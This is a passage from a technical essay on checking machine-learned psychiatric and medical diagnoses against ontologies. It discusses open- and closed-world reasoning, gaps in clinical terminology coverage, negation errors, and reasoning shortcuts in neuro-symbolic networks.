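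The closed-world reading can create contradictions. Suppose a record states that an episode was either manic or hypomanic. A program can't prove that it was manic, so it concludes that it wasn't, and it rules out "hypomanic" in the same way. Together, these conclusions contradict the record. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* quotes a 1977 paper that proves this can't happen in Horn databases, whose rules never conclude "A or B". Datalog rules have the same restriction, but it means that whoever enters the data has to guess which kind of episode it was or leave it out.

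*Temporal Minimal-World Semantics for Sparse ABoxes* (2021) proposes a compromise between open-world and closed-world reasoning for ontologies in a version of EL with ⊥. Queries without negation get the usual open-world answers. For negated parts of a query, the method first adds everything the ontology implies about the patient, then treats whatever is still missing as false.

Suppose a researcher searches for patients without a manic or mixed episode, and one patient's record lists bipolar I but no episodes. A plain database search would include this patient, but the compromise would not, because the ontology implies that the patient has had such an episode. The compromise still can't find an episode that neither the record nor the ontology implies, so patient 3 would still appear to have had no mixed episodes.

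A more direct remedy is to record "yes", "no" and "not asked" as separate answers. A checker can then safely treat a symptom as absent when a clinician asked about it and the patient didn't have it. Kim and Wang's data format doesn't make this distinction. When they asked the language models for direct diagnoses, they explained in the prompt that a patient without a record has "no related data", which could mean that the patient had no symptoms or that nobody had asked.

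*MENTALBENCH* tests how language models handle such gaps, using 24,750 artificial cases generated with MentalKG. In 6,525 cases, the symptoms fit two disorders and the fact that would distinguish the two is missing, so the correct answer is both. Another 13,050 cases include the distinguishing fact and have one correct answer. A model has to choose exactly the right diagnosis or diagnoses from four options.

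| Model | Both diagnoses remain possible | Only one remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 22% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 9% |

GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly on the first kind of case because they often chose one diagnosis when the evidence allowed two. Gemma tended to keep both even when the evidence excluded one. Newer models may do better, but a logical check can make the same two mistakes. A closed-world program could wrongly eliminate one of the two diagnoses because it treats a missing fact as false. An open-world reasoner would keep both, but it might also keep the other two options, since missing symptoms don't rule them out.

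*MENTALBENCH* has a further 3,450 cases that consist of informal, incomplete accounts by patients. It deliberately leaves out enough information for these cases to fall below the DSM-5 thresholds, but experts confirmed that the remaining evidence pointed to the intended diagnosis. GPT 5.1 chose that diagnosis in 90% of the cases. A closed-world program that applied the thresholds to the recorded symptoms would reject it.

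## Inputs without matching terms and labels with the wrong meaning

A check can also go wrong when the axioms are complete and correct but the patient facts don't match the clinical note. Suppose a psychiatrist writes "Depression 2019, hypomania 2022. No mania." about a patient with bipolar II. The ontology contains the two bipolar axioms and an axiom that nobody with single episode depressive disorder has had a hypomanic episode. It is written in EL with ⊥, which has no negation, so the software translating the note leaves out any condition recorded as absent.

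For this note, the software should enter a depressive episode and a hypomanic episode. The checker then vetoes a wrong label of single episode depressive disorder and passes the correct label, bipolar II. Four kinds of mistake can change this:

- The software finds no matching term for "hypomania" and leaves the episode out.
- It chooses a term that is too general and enters only "mood episode".
- It chooses a wrong term and enters "manic episode".
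- It misses the "No" in "No mania" and enters a manic episode as well as the hypomanic one.

| Mistake | Entry for raised mood | Single episode depressive disorder (wrong label) | Bipolar II (correct label) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hypomanic episode | Vetoed | Passes |
| No matching term | Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Term too general | Mood episode | Passes | Passes |
| Wrong term | Manic episode | Passes | Vetoed |
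| Lost negation | Hypomanic and manic episode | Vetoed | Vetoed |

When a term is missing or too general, the patient facts are still true but less informative. By the monotonicity argument, this can let a wrong diagnosis through but can't make an open-world checker veto a correct one. A wrong term or a lost negation adds a false fact, which in this case contradicts bipolar II. The wrong term also replaces the true fact, so both labels get the wrong result.

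Replacing a term with a more general one is safe only for conditions that the patient has. Suppose the ontology also has terms for recorded absences, and the software replaces "mania" in "No mania" with "mood episode". The resulting fact, "no mood episode", is false because the patient was depressed in 2019, and it could lead the checker to veto every mood disorder. For absences, a narrower term is safe, because someone who has never had mania has also never had mania with psychotic symptoms.

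Recording absences can still help the checker catch misreadings. If the record includes "no manic episode" and the software misreads "hypomania" as "mania", the record contradicts itself. The checker finds the contradiction when it tests the record alone, before it can veto anything. It can't detect a lost negation this way, because the "no manic episode" entry is then missing.

### How often a matching term is missing

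Many hospitals keep a problem list of each patient's diagnoses and unexplained findings. Fung and Srinivasan, in *The UMLS-CORE Project*, collected the terms used in these lists for 14 million patients at six large healthcare institutions. They compared the 14,395 most frequent terms with the 2008 edition of the UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies maintained by the US National Library of Medicine. About 8% had no exact match. Just over half of these were too detailed, such as a term that combined an enlarged prostate with obstruction and an age-related cancer risk. A coder could use the term for an enlarged prostate with obstruction, but that would leave out the cancer risk.

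On average, two institutions' lists overlapped by 21%, with a range from 11% to 29%. Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number that appear in either list, so two lists of 1,000 concepts with a 21% overlap share about 347. Only 38% of all concepts appeared in more than one institution's list, but they accounted for 77% of use. So a translation table made at one hospital would probably cover many everyday diagnoses at another but miss most of the rare ones.

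Software may fail to match a term even when the terminology contains it. Campbell, Xu and Fung (2011), in *Can SNOMED CT fulfill the vision of a compositional terminology?*, examined 598 of 63,952 problem-list terms that had no mapping to SNOMED CT. They estimated that 7.5% were too ambiguous to code. Of the rest, 38.1% had a published SNOMED CT term. Another 60.4% needed a composed expression, which combines several terms, for example a disorder and a body part. SNOMED CT could not express the remaining 1.5%.

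Composed expressions can lose information too. About 28.5% of the composed content couldn't be fully defined, so a reasoner could use only part of its meaning. All of these percentages describe terms that had already failed to match, so they don't measure what share of an ordinary patient's record lacks a term.

Both studies are old, so their figures may be out of date. SNOMED CT has grown, and Britain's National Health Service adopted it as a core terminology in 2018, so problem lists there may now be more alike. More recent studies find good coverage of diagnoses and larger gaps for other kinds of terms. *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) matched 3,472 terms from a Korean cancer centre to SNOMED CT and found an exact match for 97.8% of the diagnoses and only a broader one for the other 2.2%.

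However, 43.3% of the terms for imaging tests and 40.7% of those for radiation therapy had only a broader match. SNOMED CT couldn't represent details such as the patient's position during a scan or the arrangement of the radiation fields. Axioms about diagnoses rarely depend on such details, though the absence of a finding on a low-dose scan may be weaker evidence than its absence on a standard one.

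The high figure for diagnoses also depended on composed expressions. About a fifth of the exact matches for diagnoses needed one, as did about four fifths of those for laboratory tests. Software that looks up only ready-made terms would miss these matches or substitute more general terms. Jang and colleagues also had five specialists do the matching and two others review each result, which a hospital can't do for every new note.

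*Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology* shows why a single coverage figure isn't enough. It covers 2,054 frequently used terms from primary care, which produced 2,083 entries. Of these, 85.5% matched a SNOMED CT concept fully, 5.9% matched a broader concept, 6.6% matched a narrower or inexact concept, and 2.0% matched none. The study counts the narrower and inexact matches as partial coverage, but a checker that treats them as exact could record false facts, such as "acute sinusitis" for a patient whose note mentions only "sinusitis".

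Specialists don't always agree on whether an ontology has a matching term. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses* (2025), two people separately matched 827 terms related to adverse drug events to SNOMED CT. One found no match for 3.2% of the terms and the other for 7.0%. After discussion, 4.7% still had no match. Information about a patient's circumstances is harder to code. *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* reports no suitable SNOMED CT concept for 35 (18.5%) of 189 factors that affect clinical decisions.

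### Choosing the wrong term

Clinicians write the same diagnosis in many ways, which makes terms hard to find even when the ontology contains them. In *Diagnosis decoded* (2025), a study of German discharge summaries, 87 entries for diabetes contained nine versions of the name, including "DM", "DMII" and the misspelling "Diabetes Melitas". Abbreviations appeared in 92% of the diagnosis sections.

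*Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) compared two clinicians with commercial software at coding diagnoses from rheumatology letters. A panel that included both clinicians and could see their codes then agreed on the right SNOMED CT codes for 102 lines of text. The clinicians matched the panel exactly in 78% of cases on average, and the software in 62%. When a line contained several diagnoses, the clinicians' figure fell to 21% and the software's to zero.

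One clinician coded "Mild colitis" as "disorder of colon", which is true but too general, so an axiom about colitis would have no effect on that patient. The software misread "RAD" in a line about narrowed heart arteries and added "reactive airway disease" to the patient's facts. The letter doesn't mention this lung disease, and any axiom about it could cause a wrong veto.

Del-Pinto and colleagues also counted the steps between each chosen code and the panel's code in the SNOMED CT hierarchy. For a consistency check, the direction of those steps matters more than their number. A code one step above the right one is less specific but still true, whereas going one step below may add a detail that is false. The panel rated 88% of the software's codes "good" or "acceptable", but the "acceptable" rating allowed codes that were too broad, too narrow or plainly wrong, as long as the main clinical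 meaning came through.

### Losing a negation

Radiology reports often mention findings that the patient doesn't have, as in "no evidence of dissection". Weng, Huang and colleagues tested how well software recognises these in English-language reports from three hospital branches in Taiwan (*Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, 2026). They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. GPT-5.3 Chat scored 0.974 after seeing ten examples. Smaller networks trained on 4,200 labelled reports scored between 0.982 and 0.985.

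These scores apply to twelve alert keywords, such as "fracture" and "tumor", in reports from the hospitals that supplied the training data. The categories also suit an alert system better than a checker. Weng and colleagues put "no fracture" in the same category as a statement that doctors couldn't assess a possible fracture because the patient moved during the scan. Neither should trigger an alert, but a checker that records both as absences will treat the possible fracture as ruled out.

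The remaining errors often come from ordinary ways of writing notes. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* (2026) gives the example "Diarrhea, nausea negative", in which "negative" may apply to both symptoms or only to nausea. The extraction program in *An Extraction Tool for Venous Thromboembolism Symptom Identification in Primary Care Notes* (2025) missed a negation because someone had misspelled "denies", so it recorded symptoms the patient had denied.

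Newer language models still make some of these mistakes. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (2026), GPT-5.2 assigned 83 categories that were missing from the notes' reference labels. On review, 45 of these were probably right. The others included negation errors, guesses based on a patient's medication, and past problems recorded as current ones.

Even a low error rate adds up over a whole record. If each of 20 findings has an independent 0.5% chance of becoming a false fact, about one record in ten will contain at least one false fact. Most of these won't cause a veto, because no axiom connects them to the proposed diagnosis.

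### Reporting what a check left out

A doctor who sees that a diagnosis passed the check may assume that the reasoner compared it with the whole note. If the software found no term for "hypomania", the result should read something like "No contradiction found. Not checked: hypomania 2022." The doctor can then notice that the unchecked episode rules out single episode depressive disorder.

The message should also list findings that the software replaced with a more general term, such as "Hypomania 2022, checked only as a mood episode", so that the doctor can see what was lost. For a veto, the message should show the original text behind each fact in the justification. If "manic episode" appears next to "No mania", the doctor can then see the mistake. A veto message doesn't need to list omitted or generalized findings, because adding the missing information couldn't reverse the veto.

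Hospitals already use displays that could support this. *From Admission to Discharge* (2025) describes a problem list that shows a clinician's text in italics until a specialist has coded it. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* (2026) describes a system at University College London Hospitals that displays suggested SNOMED CT codes beside the note and lets the clinician choose which to add. Clinicians who confirm codes this way can also catch wrong terms and lost negations before a checker uses them. However, they won't notice a finding if the software suggests no code for it, unless the display marks it.

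### Diseases that the classifier has no label for

The classifier may also lack a label for the patient's condition. Suppose it can output only bipolar I, bipolar II and recurrent depressive disorder, and the patient has schizophrenia. The checker may reject all three labels, but it can't replace them with schizophrenia because it tests only the labels the classifier outputs. Adding schizophrenia to the ontology doesn't change this, although a reasoner may then be able to derive the diagnosis from the record without the classifier.

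Adjusting the scores can hide the problem. Suppose the classifier gives 0.5 to bipolar II, 0.3 to bipolar I and 0.2 to recurrent depressive disorder. According to the record, the patient has never had a manic, mixed or hypomanic episode, which rules out both bipolar diagnoses. DeepEL's rescaling would then raise recurrent depressive disorder from 0.2 to 1.0, although the patient doesn't have it, and the only sign of the error would be the discarded probability of 0.8.

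A fourth label, "none of these", would help if the training cases included patients with other diseases. Without it, developers can at least have patients referred to a doctor when the checker rejects every label. In such cases, the record may contain a false fact, or the patient may have a disease that the classifier has no label for. The second explanation probably applies to Patient 20 in Kim and Wang's study, whose psychotic symptoms fit none of the four available mood disorders.

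### When a network learns the wrong meaning

A network's outputs sometimes have misleading names even though nobody has mistranslated anything. Developers can train a network to recognise concepts, such as symptoms, and use fixed rules to derive a diagnosis from them. If the training cases are labelled with diagnoses but not symptoms, the output called "symptom A" may come to represent something else.

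*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem using the example of a self-driving car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. During training, the network sees pictures with the correct action, "stop" or "go", but nobody tells it which pictures contain pedestrians. It can learn to classify pedestrians as red lights and still choose the right action every time.

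The mistake becomes dangerous when developers reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the network reports a red light and the ambulance drives on. In Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, the car's explanation would also be wrong, because it gives a red light as the reason for stopping when the car stopped for a pedestrian.

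The 2023 study calls this a reasoning shortcut. The network fits the training labels as well as possible, but its concepts don't match the true ones. More training pictures of the same kind don't help, because the network already gets every action right.

The number of possible shortcuts depends on the rules. Let g be the true combination of concepts in a picture, α(g) the combination that the network reports and β the rule that turns concepts into an action. In the simplest case, where α(g) depends only on g, the number of ways to fit the training labels perfectly is

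$$N = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\}.$$

𝟙 is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Two concepts, red light and pedestrian, give four combinations. Only an empty road with no red light means "go", so the network has to report that combination correctly. The other three all mean "stop", and for each of them the network can report any of the three. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every action right, of which 26 are shortcuts.

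According to Marconato and colleagues, the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the network's structure. The problem arises when nobody labels the concepts directly, so it can affect classifiers that developers train through an ontology, for example with DeepEL, if the training data label only the conclusions. It doesn't affect an ordinary classifier that developers train on confirmed diagnoses and check with a reasoner afterwards, though such a classifier can still rely on irrelevant clues.

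### Swapping two symptoms of schizophrenia

The ICD-11 criteria for schizophrenia allow a similar mistake. A patient needs at least two of the symptoms (a) to (g), including at least one of the first four. Suppose developers train seven symptom detectors, and the only training label is whether each patient meets this rule. If the detector for (a) learns to detect (b) and the detector for (b) learns to detect (a), the total number of symptoms and the number from the first four both stay the same. The rule then gives the same answer for every patient, so nobody can discover the swap from its results.

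This is an inference from the wording of the criteria, not an experimental result. It agrees with a theorem in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026), which applies to networks where each output should stand for exactly one concept. If swapping two concepts leaves every constraint satisfied, the constraints don't determine what the outputs mean.

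There are 4! = 24 ways to arrange the detectors for (a) to (d) and 3! = 6 ways to arrange those for (e) to (g), giving 144 arrangements, only one of which is right. A swap between the two groups would change some results. For example, a patient with only (e) and (f) doesn't meet the rule, but would appear to meet it if the detectors for (a) and (e) were swapped.

The diagnosis of schizophrenia remains correct in all 144 arrangements, but the reported symptoms may be wrong. If another axiom in the ontology mentions only symptom (a), the checker could reject a correct diagnosis of a different disorder because the patient has (b). A doctor who reads the justification would find a symptom that isn't in the notes. If no other axiom distinguishes the symptoms, checking against the ontology won't reveal the swap.

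The likelihood of such a swap depends on the network. A network that starts from random weights has no information about the names of its outputs. A language model that receives each symptom's name and definition will probably not swap symptoms systematically, though it can still misread a note.

Developers can search for shortcuts before training. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that lists every assignment of concepts to outputs that the constraints permit. In one of their examples, four outputs should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the constraints require the first and last to add up to 3 and the two in the middle to do the same. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy this. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two. (The paper gives four, which is the number if different outputs may stand for the same digit.)

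Testing pairs of concepts can miss shortcuts, because three or more concepts can rotate roles even when no two can swap. Deciding whether a set of constraints is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so the search may take exponential time for large sets. The seven symptoms have only 5,040 possible one-to-one assignments, which a computer can check almost instantly.

### Removing the shortcuts

Developers can add labels for the concepts, train the same network on several tasks with different rules, or require it to preserve enough information to reconstruct its input. The last option prevents two different combinations of concepts from producing the same output. The table shows how many ways of fitting the training data remain in the two examples. For schizophrenia, the count includes only one-to-one exchanges between detectors.

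| Added to the training | Traffic | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 144 |
| A second task that depends on one concept | 4 | 36 |
| Reconstruction of the input | 6 | 144 |
| Enough concept labels | 1 | 1 |

In the traffic example, the second task is the ambulance rule, under which only pedestrians require a stop. In all four remaining possibilities, the network identifies pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether it reports a red light when a pedestrian is present. For schizophrenia, the second task could be diagnosing another disorder whose criteria depend on symptom (a) alone. Training on both diagnoses would fix the meaning of (a), but the network could still swap the meanings of (b), (c) and (d).

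Adding rules therefore helps only if the new rules distinguish between the confused concepts. Developers can't just make up such rules, because a medical axiom also has to be true. Marconato and colleagues note that experts may be unavailable, and that extra constraints may rule out the intended concepts along with the unintended ones.

Reconstruction has no effect on the swapped symptoms. A network that always reports (a) as (b) and (b) as (a) loses no information, so it can still reconstruct the input perfectly.

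The most direct remedy is to label the concepts, and a few well-chosen labels can be enough to rule out swaps. Suppose a psychiatrist records that one patient has exactly symptoms (a), (b), (e) and (f), and another has exactly (a), (c), (e) and (g). Among the first four symptoms, (a) occurs in both patients, (b) only in the first, (c) only in the second and (d) in neither. No two of the last three symptoms occur in exactly the same patients either, so any swap within either group produces an error on at least one patient. Takemura and colleagues prove more generally that very few labels can be enough in favourable cases. But a network would need many more examples to learn to recognise the symptoms in new patients.

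Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use prototypes to get more out of a few labels. Their network converts each input into a point in a mathematical space. The average position of the labelled examples of a concept is its prototype, and the network assigns a new input to concepts according to how close it is to each prototype. If $d_c$ is the squared distance from the input to the prototype of concept c, the probability of that concept is

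$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d_{c'}}}.$$

With two prototypes at squared distances of 1 and 3, the closer concept gets about 0.88 and the other 0.12. During training, both the rules and the distances to the labelled examples influence each adjustment, which makes it harder for the network to satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts.

With one labelled example per concept, this raised the average F1 score for the concepts from 4% to 96% on an artificial task with handwritten digits, and from 25% to 94% on a second artificial task. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report improvements on real driving scenes. I expect smaller gains on clinical notes, because their proof that prototypes reduce the number of shortcuts assumes that inputs with the same concept lie close together. Two handwritten threes look fairly similar, but one patient may describe hearing voices at night and another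 may say that the radio comments on everything he does.

The way developers connect the network to the rules can also affect the number of shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each network output to exactly one logical statement and reports fewer shortcuts on digit tasks than with earlier methods that use soft probabilities.

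In one of the shortcuts they study, a network satisfies a rule by never reporting that the rule's condition holds, rather than by confusing two concepts. The network gets no labelled pictures of the digit 6, only the rule that a picture shows a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. It can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for a turned picture, and so never learn what a 6 looks like. In the same way, a network could satisfy the axiom that everyone with bipolar I has had a manic or mixed episode by never diagnosing bipolar I. Training on labelled cases of bipolar I would penalise this, but training only on rules applied to unlabelled records wouldn't.

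The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling as an open problem. Developers of a medical system need some labelling anyway to test the detectors. Clinicians can mark the symptoms in a sample of records that includes patients with (a) but not (b), and others with (b) but not (a). If the two detectors have swapped roles, their outputs will be wrong for these patients even though every diagnosis of schizophrenia is right.
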